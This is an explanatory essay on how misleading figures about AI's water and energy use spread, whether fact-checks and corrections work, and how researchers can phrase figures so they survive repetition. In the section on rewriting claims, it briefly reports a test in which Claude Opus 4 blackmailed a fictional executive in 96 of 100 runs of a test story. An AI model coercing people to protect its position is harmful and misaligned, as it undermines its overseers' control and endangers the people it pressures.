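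McDermott and Sanders, of the Associated Press, report that in an earlier poll in September 2025, about four in ten US adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact. Fewer were that concerned about meat production, air travel or cryptocurrency. Livestock emits many times as much greenhouse gas as AI does, so public concern doesn't match the size of the emissions.

### Does anyone measure belief in the figures?

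None of these polls included a question about how much water or electricity people think a prompt uses. No published poll of a representative sample appears to have included one, or a question about what share of AI researchers people think expect extinction, though pollsters have asked people about their own fear of extinction. The closest evidence comes from two small surveys.

*From Perception to Action* reports a 2025 survey of 77 people recruited through mailing lists, LinkedIn and targeted emails. Asked how a ChatGPT query compares with a Google search, 37 people said it uses five times as much energy, 25 gave the famous ratio of ten times, and 6 said twice. Another 4 said the same or less, and 5 didn't know.

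The headline result, that 88.3% misjudged the energy, is doubtful. That percentage is 68 people, exactly the number who answered two, five or ten times. But the paper itself puts the energy of a prompt at nearly ten times that of a search, comparing 0.3 to 0.4 Wh with 0.04 Wh. If the 88.3% came from this question, it counts the 25 most accurate people as wrong. The right answer is also uncertain, because Google's only published figure for a search, 0.3 Wh from 2009, would make the two about equal.

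Another question asked how many prompts use as much energy as one full charge of an iPhone 14. The paper gives 30 to 40 as the correct answer, which was not among the options of 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Of the 77 respondents, 41 chose 100 or more, which implies that a prompt uses much less energy than it does. Some may have picked a large number because it sounded like heavy energy use. Taken at face value, though, the answers don't suggest that press coverage had given these people inflated estimates.

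The second survey also shows how a pollster can plant a figure. In May 2023, a month after the first estimate of a bottle per 10 to 50 responses, Verasight asked 1,000 US adults whether they knew that a typical conversation with ChatGPT takes about 16 ounces of water, roughly a bottle. The question gave no range, model or source. The options were yes (9.6%), no (65.6%) and "What's ChatGPT?" (24.8%), so respondents could not say they doubted the figure. Verasight's summary, *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water*, then treated the "no" answers as ignorance of a fact.

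Everyone who took the poll had now read the figure once, which is enough to produce the illusory truth effect. That was only a thousand people, but readers of the summary also saw the figure, with a polling company's name on it. The result does show that few Americans had heard the claim by then, and the true share may be below 9.6%, since some people say yes to avoid looking uninformed.

A better survey question would ask people for a figure instead of supplying one. Myers and colleagues asked what percentage of climate scientists had reached a conclusion and let people choose any number from 0 to 100. A pollster could ask about AI researchers' views on extinction in the same way. The pollster could also ask how much water a prompt uses, with a "don't know" option, and then ask where people had heard their figure.

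### Which comes first, the figure or the worry?

Sarah Porter, who directs the Kyl Center for Water Policy at Arizona State University, told Axios that projected water demand is "not eyebrow-raising" and that concern about water is largely a "substitute" for concerns about a fast-growing industry. On that view, people who already dislike AI adopt inflated figures, such as the bottle of water, because the figures give them a concrete reason for their dislike.

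Several poll results fit Porter's view. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% were concerned about AI in general. Pew found that 66% of liberal Democrats thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 38% of other Democrats and 31% of Republicans. This pattern resembles the older divide over environmental issues. The reason Quinnipiac's respondents gave most often was electricity costs, and none of the famous figures is about household bills.

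People may also overestimate small uses of energy without press coverage. Attari, DeKay and Davidson (2010), in *Public perception of energy consumption and savings*, asked 505 people about household, transport and recycling activities and found that they underestimated energy use by a factor of 2.8 on average. *Consumers' perceptions of energy use and energy savings*, a review of 14 studies, found that people tend to guess too high for appliances that use little electricity and too low for those that use a lot. A chatbot prompt uses very little, so someone who had never heard the bottle figure might still guess too high.

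The best poll evidence on the other side is Pew's finding that 63% of people who had heard a lot about data centres thought them mostly bad for the environment, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little. But hearing more may not be the cause, because worried people read more about the subject and people who live near a proposed site hear more about it whether they want to or not. The gap was wider for home energy costs (67% against 42%), which again suggests that the figures per prompt are not the main source of these views.

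Experiments give firmer support to the idea that repeated figures can themselves contribute to belief. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed participants claims for eight seconds each and asked about their truth 15 minutes later. In the larger of their two experiments, 110 people who accepted climate science rated new claims from climate sceptics at about 3.0 on a six-point scale, where 6 meant definitely true. They rated sceptical claims they had already seen at about 3.7, just past the midpoint. New claims that matched their own views scored about 3.9, so prior attitude mattered, but a single repetition closed most of the gap. A person who likes AI could come to find the bottle figure plausible in the same way.

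However, Jiang and colleagues measured whether people thought the claims were true, not whether they became less worried about the climate. Whether belief affects worry is disputed. Myers and colleagues cite studies in which learning about scientific agreement made people more certain and more supportive of action, but they also cite a critic, Dan Kahan, who disagrees. Belief and worry probably affect each other, and figures probably do more to shape what uneasy people worry about than to make calm people uneasy, though the existing data can't confirm this.

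An experiment could test whether figures make people worry about AI or whether people who already worry are more likely to believe the figures. Researchers would first record what people think of AI, then randomly show them the bottle figure, the 1 mL estimate or no figure, and measure their worry that day and a month later. If figures create worry, the bottle group should end up more worried than the group that saw no figure, even among people who liked AI at the start. If worry comes first, the groups should differ in their estimates of water use but hardly in their worry, and those who still believe the bottle figure after a month should mostly be people who already disliked AI.

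Asking the same people repeatedly over several years would show whether belief in a figure usually comes before or after a rise in worry. It is too late to do this for autumn 2024, when the Washington Post published its bottle-of-water figure, because Pew did not ask about data centres until January 2026.

Developers may already be running a rougher test. Aaron Bilyeu, of the data centre developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure, told Axios that the "court of public opinion" had ruled out using up water for cooling. If concern about water drives the opposition, it should weaken where a company promises a building that evaporates no water. If Porter is right, opponents will remain but talk about noise or electricity bills instead.

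## What corrections achieve

A correction can lower belief in a claim, stop people from relying on it when they reason about something else, change how they feel about the subject, or slow its spread. Researchers usually measure only one or two of these effects, which is partly why some report that corrections work and others report that they fail. Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on correcting a well-known statistic about AI, so the evidence comes mostly from politics, health and immigration.

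### Belief in the claim

*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested 22 fact-checks simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. On a five-point scale, the fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points, while exposure to the claims raised it by less than 0.07. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

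The effects had shrunk by the follow-up. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022), by a team that includes both Porter and Wood, reports that the follow-up in three of the countries detected an effect for 11 of 17 claims, and that on average 40% of the original effect was left. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation that helped to run the study with its counterparts Africa Check and Chequeado, wrote in *Fact checking works* (2021) that people "retained factual information for weeks afterwards". The partners had decided to publish the result whatever it was, which is a good safeguard, but the summary did not mention the shrinkage, a qualification that made their own work look less effective.

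Coppock and colleagues then ran eight experiments with 17,681 participants during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. They took 21 false claims spreading at the time and randomly assigned people to see nothing, the claim, or the claim followed by a PolitiFact fact-check. Participants rated their belief from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 100 (certain it is true). The false claims raised belief by 4.3 points and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5, so people who saw both ended up about 6 points below people who saw neither. Two-thirds of that difference remained after a week, and half, or roughly 3 points, remained after more than two weeks.

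Carey, Guess and colleagues found more discouraging results in the United States, Britain and Canada in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*. Fact-checks on four false claims, including that antibiotics cure Covid-19, immediately lowered belief by 0.09 to 0.24 standard deviations. When the researchers questioned the same people again weeks later in the American and British surveys, the effect had disappeared, even among those who had read the fact-checks twice.

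It probably matters that Coppock's team showed people a false claim before correcting it, while Carey's team showed no false claims. Coppock's corrections were partly countering the effect of the experiment itself, whereas Carey's fact-checks had to change beliefs that people already held about a subject that was in the news every day between surveys. People who have been hearing about the bottle of water since 2024 are in much the same position as Carey's participants.

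### Why the pooled results disagree

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have produced estimates of the effect of corrections that range from very large to about zero. Much of the disagreement disappears once the results are in the same unit and sorted by the kind of claim. A 2017 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues found effects of more than one standard deviation. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, separated claims that experimenters had made up from misinformation that was already circulating. They reported correlations, which the formula d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) converts into standard deviations.

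| Source | Claims corrected | Fall in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | Many kinds | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Walter and Murphy | Made up for the experiment | 1.09 (r = .48) |
| Walter and Murphy | Already circulating | 0.28 (r = .14) |
| Chan and Albarracín | Scientific | 0.39 |
| Carey and colleagues (one study) | Covid-19 myths, already circulating | 0.09 to 0.24 |

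Corrections are very effective against a story that people read minutes earlier in a lab, but much less effective against claims they have long been familiar with, such as the famous AI figures.

The 0.39 in the table comes from a 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Dolores Albarracín, which is better known for concluding in its abstract that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation "were, on average, not successful". The average effect, after some coding mistakes were later corrected, was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that the null result comes from pooling two different measurements.

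In an invented example, people rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they believe that a prompt uses a bottle of water. People who have never encountered the claim average 20, those who have just read it average 60, and those who read the claim and then a correction average 40.

- false belief that the correction removed: 60 − 40 = 20
- false belief that persisted: 40 − 20 = 20
- average, with persistence counted as negative: (20 − 20) ÷ 2 = 0

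A score of zero therefore means that a correction removed half of the damage, though most readers would take it to mean that the correction did nothing. Simmons (2025) split the real data in this way in *Meaningless Means #4* and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of −0.39. Simmons asks people not to cite either number because the underlying studies are too different to average, but the split is enough to explain the null result.

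In their reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the pooling. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so combining them let the analysis use all the data. They also found signs that researchers who study corrections leave their failures unpublished, while researchers who study persistence leave out the cases where little persisted. Combining the two made the distribution of results look balanced. This selective publication is a good reason to suspect that even 0.39 is too high. The balance is a weaker defence of the combined average, because a distribution can look balanced when results are missing from both sides.

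The 0.11 figure has itself spread much like the figures about AI. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis (35%) took it to mean that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín recounted and found 6. For example, they reject the complaint about one paper that cites them as confirming the "ineffectiveness" of debunking, because its author had referred to the combined effect, though hardly any reader of that paper would know the difference.

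### Reasoning after a correction

People can accept that a claim is false and still use it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the classic experiment, published by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in 1994, people read a series of bulletins about a warehouse fire. An early bulletin mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one reported that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked why there had been so much smoke.

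After a correction, people still lean slightly towards the false claim on average. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of r = −.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with no influence at all. The result was only just statistically significant. This average effect is smaller than First Draft's guide for journalists, *The psychology of misinformation*, suggests when it warns that after exposure to misinformation "it's very hard to get it out of our heads". In Simmons's split, the remaining effect was larger for scientific claims, at 0.39, perhaps because people already hold beliefs about such subjects.

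Someone might know that the 519 mL figure was wrong and still list water first among the reasons not to use a chatbot. That would be an example of continued influence, and testing whether people recall the correction would not detect it.

### Do corrections backfire?

For some years the best-known finding about corrections was that they can strengthen the false beliefs they are meant to correct. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported an experiment with 130 students, some of whom read a news story with a correction stating that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, against 34% of those who did not.

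Larger tests have not confirmed this. Coppock and colleagues describe earlier work by Porter and Wood on 63 issues, in which corrections improved accuracy on more than 96% and reduced it on none. In their own experiments, 20 fact-checks produced a statistically significant fall in false belief and none increased it. Nyhan and Reifler were also on Carey's team, which found that in the United States the fact-checks worked better on people who approved of Donald Trump than on those who did not. So a researcher who holds back a correction for fear of strengthening the claim is worrying about a rare effect.

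Other side effects have better support. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports online experiments with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, which measured belief in true claims as well as false ones to detect such effects. Carey's fact-checks of the false claim that China had built the virus as a weapon also lowered belief that it had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, which none of them mentioned. Most experts rejected the laboratory escape idea when the team designed the study, but later reports made it more plausible. Similarly, telling people that "the bottle of water is a myth" could lead them to dismiss the much better evidence that data centres strain some local water systems on hot days.

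### Attitudes

People's wrong estimates often go along with their opinions, so it seems natural that correcting an estimate would change the opinion. Immigration is the best-studied case, because people greatly overestimate the size of immigrant populations. In one US survey, the average guess was 28% when the true share was 12%.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run over 11 years, in which some people were told the true size of the foreign-born population and others were not. The information changed people's estimates but did not shift their views on whether to admit more or fewer immigrants in any consistent direction. Sides writes on the politics site Good Authority that, in one experiment, estimates fell by 6 points among people who read the correct figure and by 11 points among those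 who guessed first and were then corrected.

The individual experiments also show how easily a single result could mislead. An early version of Hopkins and colleagues (2016) reports four experiments that used a scale from 1 (admit many more immigrants) to 5 (admit many fewer). In 2006, people who received a correction scored 3.74, against 3.51 for those who only guessed, as if the correction had backfired. In 2008, people who received the information scored 3.53 against 3.83, as if it had worked. In two larger experiments in 2010, the effect was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, so there was probably no effect. People who had overestimated most reacted no differently from the rest.

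The paper suggests that the attitude may cause the misperception, rather than the reverse. People who dislike immigration for other reasons may guess a high number because it fits their view. This resembles Sarah Porter's view that worry about AI's water use stands in for other worries about the industry. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected beliefs about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare and again found little change in attitudes. They attribute this to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", in which people who lose one reason for a view turn to another.

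Corrections on other subjects show the same pattern. Coppock's fact-checks moved feelings towards the politicians and groups involved by less than a quarter of a point out of 100. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* describes a similar test in 2021. According to Coppock and colleagues' summary, 39% of the effect on belief remained after two weeks, and attitudes to vaccines had not changed. Sides mentions an exception, an experiment in which facts about immigrants' work and command of English, as well as their number, increased support for immigration.

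The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,010 registered voters, of whom 29% viewed data centres favourably and 48% unfavourably. The pollsters told them that modern data centres recycle water as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. 37% said this made them more supportive, and 6% said it made them less supportive. The memo calls this a "net shift" of 31 points and presents it as proof that opposition to data centres rests on misinformation.

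The Rainey Center's memo advises companies and policymakers on how to win support for data centres, and its poll tests messages for that purpose. The poll had no control group. Voters read a favourable statement and then answered "Does knowing this information change your view of data centers?", so the 31 points measure self-reported change, right after a hint about the expected answer. The published questions ask for an overall opinion of data centres only before the messages. The memo does report a related attitude twice. At first, 57% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and after a series of questions about AI and jobs, some with reassuring counter-arguments, 59% were.

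The recycling message is also incomplete, because it describes closed cooling systems and omits the data centres that evaporate most of the water they take. Another message, which did best of the eight arguments tested, told voters that "there have been a lot of lies spread about data centers" and that new ones bring their own power and recycle water. Such messages may win support, but they replace one overgeneralisation with another and leave people no better informed.

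### Further spread

The best data on how corrections affect the spread of posts come from Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write notes to add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a group of similar posts whose notes never appeared, weighted so that the group's earlier growth matched.

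After a note appeared, reposts ran 46.1% lower than in the comparison, likes 44.1% lower and views 13.5% lower. Over a post's whole life the reduction in reposts was only 11.6%. The two results fit together if about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived, since 46.1% of the remaining quarter is 11.5%. The delay matters more than anything else they measured:

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts |
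|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that received a note after more than 47 hours even gained 13.6% more views than the comparison, perhaps because the note drew attention back to them. Notes also appear to provoke angrier replies, according to the review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). Estimates of the overall effect differ a good deal. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% and a later one, by the same researchers, that found no effect on engagement. Slaughter's two percentages suggest one possible reason for the gap, since the result depends on whether the count begins with the note or with the post.

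Three years on, most proposed notes still appear late or never. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) reports that X publishes 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before someone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict.

The scoring formula explains part of the wait. X estimates how much more helpful raters find a note than their usual generosity and political leaning would predict. It then shrinks that estimate when there are few ratings, as if about nine extra people had rated the note at zero:

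score = average surplus × ratings ÷ (ratings + 9)

X publishes a note only if it reaches a score of 0.40, among other conditions. A note with an average surplus of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach that score (0.6 × 18 ÷ 27), and one with 0.5 needs 36. The rule protects against a few friends voting a note through. But Laprevotte found that many notes with good ratings stop receiving new ones. Of the older notes that lacked only enough ratings, 44.3% received no more from established raters after the first day. An alternative rule that Laprevotte tested on past data would have published 35,945 more of the 857,256 notes, but for notes that X also published, it would have sped up publication by a median of only 0.9 hours.

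More notes will not help much if nobody rates them. AI programs have been able to propose notes since July 2025, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies another feature, introduced in February 2026, in which AI helps people write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) stresses that human raters still decide which notes appear.

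A note is also attached only to a post, or to copies of an image or link in it. People encounter the bottle-of-water figure in headlines, videos and conversation too, where the note doesn't appear.

### Conversations with AI models

Some of the largest lasting changes in belief come from dialogue. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in Science in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds, belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and the drop persisted two months later. The model could respond to the particular evidence each person gave, while people writing a fact-check for a general audience have to guess what readers believe and why.

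In follow-up work, the same researchers found that the effect came mostly from the facts, since it largely disappeared when the model had to argue without them. That should be encouraging for correcting numerical claims, which are easier to check than conspiracies. But in a 2025 study in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate.

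When a chatbot answers questions about AI's footprint, the company that makes it has an interest in the answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust the chatbot less for that reason, or whether they should.

### What makes a correction work better

Corrections work better when they give people something to replace the false claim. When Johnson and Seifert told readers that investigators had found evidence of arson, fewer kept blaming the paint, because they now had another explanation for the fire. Walter and Murphy found larger effects for corrections that appealed to coherence (r = .55) than for corrections in general (r = .35). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*, Chan recommends detailed corrections and making the audience more familiar with the subject. For the bottle, that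 means giving the current estimate and explaining that the old one assumed far too much energy per email, since people who are told only that the old number is a myth can go back to believing it.

Stating the true figure as a fact in its own right may also help. *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, a four-country study, found that posts confirming accurate information got more engagement than posts refuting false information.

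Correcting a figure quickly matters for belief as well as for spread. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well after a delay and when people have already seen the claim several times. Bloggers were questioning the Post's bottle figure within months, but Ren's revision came after 20 months.

Carey's second round of fact-checks worked about as well as the first when people read it, but two rounds had no more lasting effect than one. It seems better to keep supplying corrections, for instance by printing the right figure wherever the old one is likely to come up, than to expect repetition to make them last.

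The effect of a correction also depends on who makes it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. In a 2015 study of the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels", Adam Berinsky found that a denial from a Republican politician worked better than one from a Democrat. A politician who denies a rumour that helps their own party gives up an advantage, which is a reason to believe them.

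### The corrections of AI figures so far

By these standards, Ren was close to an ideal corrector, because he had produced the bottle figure himself, still worries about AI's water use and offered a new estimate. Hao also had something to lose, and *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) describes such a correction to a book as rare. But both corrections came late, and a correction in a new printing does not reach people who have already read the old one.

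MIT Sloan's withdrawal of its ransomware paper was a weaker correction because it came with no new estimate to replace the paper's figure of 80% for attacks involving AI.

Unlike Ren, company chiefs gain if people believe them. Gizmodo covered Altman's per-query figures under a headline about his "lies", although the energy figure was probably about right. The almond comparison was a response to an exaggerated figure but was itself exaggerated, which gave people who already distrusted the company a real error to point to.

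Masley has no such stake, but found that this helped less than one might hope. In the interview with Bateman, Masley describes telling people at parties that ten Google searches still use only a tiny amount of energy. They asked why Masley was defending AI and suggested that only a "tech bro" would, without disputing the arithmetic.

### Did the coverage change?

Luccioni's sample of 100 articles ended in April 2025, too early to show much effect of the lower estimates, and no one appears to have repeated the search since. Repeating it on articles from 2026 would show whether the share had fallen from 53%, but not whether corrections were the reason.

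The limited evidence is mixed. The International Energy Agency dropped the ten-searches comparison from its later reports, and journalists at Sentient and CalMatters now ask researchers about the water figures and report the uncertainty. But Space Daily repeated the Post's bottle-per-email figure in June 2026, a month after Ren said it did not apply to current systems. In July, Masley told the Carnegie Endowment that the statistic "has stuck." He has long argued against it, and neither he nor Bateman gives a count to support the claim. This mixed record fits the experiments, in which people who see a correction change their minds somewhat, but most people never see it.

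Corrections also pick up errors as people repeat them. In the same podcast, Masley recalled that the mistake in Hao's book implied each resident of Cerrillos lived on about two millilitres of water a day, and that about 97% of the water in the global projection returns to its source. His own published calculation gave about 160 millilitres, and Li and colleagues' figures imply about 91%, so both podcast figures make the book look more wrong than it was. The transcript is automatic and may have introduced these errors.

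## How researchers and labs can publish figures that are hard to misquote

Corrections of AI figures have usually come late and reached few of the people who had heard the original. It is easier to publish a figure in a form that stays accurate when repeated, and researchers and labs can do more about this than they often admit. The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, for example, came from the MIT paper's own subtitle, not from reporters.

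### Before release

A figure should come with its method, even when it is published in a newspaper rather than a journal. The Washington Post's figure of 519 mL of water per email is 0.14 kWh, which Ren says came from the EcoLogits calculator, multiplied by about 3.7 litres per kWh. That calculation would have fitted on one line, but nobody printed it. As a result, critics were still guessing at the error more than a year later, and Masley reconstructed a calculation that Ren probably never did. De Vries did print his inputs, so Epoch AI could show that his figure of 2.9 Wh per query depended on very long answers.

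Luccioni and colleagues ask developers who publish energy and carbon figures to report the hardware, the location, the electricity source, the measurement uncertainty and how they divided shared energy between uses. The equivalent for a survey is the exact question and the number of people who answered it. For a model test, it is the number of different scenarios, the number of runs and how often the researchers revised a scenario before the harmful behaviour appeared.

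A published figure should always state the model, the date and the boundary, meaning what the measurement includes. Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt with a wide boundary and 0.10 Wh with a narrow one. It also reported that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so an undated figure can be off by a factor of 30 even if it was correct when published.

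Google also published only the median, which is no use for planning a university's electricity supply. One sentence can give the median, the mean and the spread, as in this one about the simulated Australian university: "The median request used 0.3 Wh and the mean 0.8 Wh, and a tenth of the requests used 58% of the energy."

Readers often take one row from a table, and researchers can usually guess which one. When a co-author of the 2019 paper on training emissions tweeted its table, people took the architecture search row as typical of all AI training. If the row's label had read "architecture search, run once and reused", anyone copying it would have seen the limitation.

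### Stating the uncertainty

Many researchers leave out the range because they expect it to make them look unsure of their work. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects readers' trust. In four online experiments, 4,249 people read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a number. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the pooled change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with the number alone.

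| Added to the number | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range would lower an average reader's trust in the number from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, and the vague sentence would lower it to about the 29th. The team then ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article. One version gave the unemployment rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Its readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians as much as the other readers did. The way the range is presented may matter too. In one experiment, trust fell when the text gave the range alone or used a "±" sign, but not when the range followed a central estimate.

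The word "estimated" by itself had no visible effect on how certain readers thought a number was. That is a problem for AI figures, which often carry no other warning. The Electric Power Research Institute kept "estimated" when it repeated the ten-searches claim, but readers probably took no notice.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used the share of Covid-19 patients in their seventies who needed hospital care (17%, with a range of 10% to 34%). On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the number. Kerr and colleagues advise communicators not to replace a known range with a general remark that "there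 is some uncertainty".

Some studies are less reassuring, including one cited by Kerr and colleagues in which people who saw a forecast of Covid-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older work in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25 to 49% of people, but dishonest or incompetent to 8 to 20%. AI figures also have much wider ranges than the unemployment rate. Epoch AI's assumptions allow anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh per answer, a factor of 40, and another review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, suggests that people respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. Doubling the width made little difference in van der Bles's experiments, but nobody seems to have tested anything close to 40-fold. It would be reasonable for readers to trust a number less when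 its range is that wide.

### Press releases and authors' own posts

A good paper doesn't help much if the press release overstates it. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they announced and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond anything in the paper, for instance if a press release claimed that wine causes cancer when the paper reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer.

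| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these counts, about seven in ten of the news stories that overstated a causal claim followed a press release that had already done so. Sumner's team put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who normally help draft press releases and approve them. The study can't prove that the press releases misled the journalists, since journalists and press release writers could both have exaggerated because of something in the paper. That is less likely, though, because other research finds that press releases are the main source of science news.

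*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found that 21% of the relevant press releases from scientific journals made stronger causal claims than the paper did, compared with 33% of those from universities. But the link between exaggeration in the releases and exaggeration in the news was similar for both.

Press offices seem able to write more accurate releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases that overstated cause and effect fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first of these studies had received wide publicity. The numbers were small, and other causes or chance could explain the fall.

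*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a later randomised trial in which nine press offices sent the researchers 312 releases just before publication. The researchers randomly chose which releases to suggest changes to. For some, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, so that a correlation was described with "may" or "linked to" instead of "causes". For others, they suggested adding an explicit caveat, such as that the study could not show that wine caused the cancer. Some releases got both suggestions, and the press offices could reject any of them.

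News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had suggested press release wording that matched it, and in 52% when they had not. Almost all of the improvement came from releases for which they had also suggested a caveat, where the share was 62%. The trial was a weak test because press offices had already become more careful and the groups' final releases barely differed. Over 30% of the offices' drafts about observational studies contained a caveat, up from under 10% two years earlier.

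Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases as journalists saw them, whichever group they had been in. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it didn't. Caveats appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in under 1% otherwise. These are correlations, so the kind of study or press office may explain some of the differences. Since four out of five stories left out a separate caveat even when the release included one, a condition is safer inside the claim itself, where a journalist has to rewrite the sentence to remove it.

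No comparable study of AI companies' announcements seems to exist. Companies usually publish these on their own websites, so an overstatement reaches the public even if every journalist is careful. Authors' own posts also reach the public directly, as the tweeted table of training emissions did.

### Two claims rewritten

Li and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 uses a 500 mL bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. The sentence is accurate, but people can easily remember the bottle and leave out the "10 to 50", which makes the claim 10 to 50 times too high. Even *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), a study of how to tell people about AI's energy use, cites Li and colleagues for the statement that one medium-length GPT-3 response requires half a litre.

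The remedy is to do the division for the reader. A version that is harder to misquote is:

"One answer from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used about a tablespoon of water (17 mL, ranging from 7 to 48 mL depending on where it ran), mostly at power plants."

A headline writer who keeps only the first half of the sentence, "One GPT-3 answer used about a tablespoon of water", still reports the central estimate. One who picks the top of the range is less than 3 times too high compared with the US average of 17 mL, whereas the bottle figure is 30 times too high. The next sentence should add that the estimate assumes 4 Wh per answer, since the result depends on that assumption.

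Google's claim of five drops of water per prompt needs the same change, although its error makes AI look better. "About 20 drops, five of them at the data centre" includes the water used by power plants, at average US rates, and stays accurate if someone quotes only the first half.

For a model test, take the claim that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs. A percentage without its denominator lets readers supply their own, and many will read 96% of conversations or 96% of threats. A better version is:

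"Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional boss in 96 of 100 runs of one test story, and in 37% of runs after researchers told it not to."

The short form here is "Claude blackmails fictional boss in 96 of 100 test runs". A reporter who dropped "fictional" would also have to drop "test runs" before the headline described real behaviour. The 37% rate gives reporters a second striking number, and readers can see from it that the first depended on the instructions.

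Nobody has tested whether these versions are repeated more accurately than the originals. A research team could quickly check its wording by asking a colleague who has not read the study to turn the sentence into an eight-word headline. If the headline is false, the sentence needs more work.

### After release

A figure should come with a named contact who can answer questions about it. No experiment seems to have measured whether this helps, but two episodes suggest it does. Sentient learned by emailing Ren that the Post's energy figure came from EcoLogits, and Hao corrected *Empire of AI* after an outside reader did the arithmetic. A contact who answers within days could have settled the argument about the bottle in 2024.

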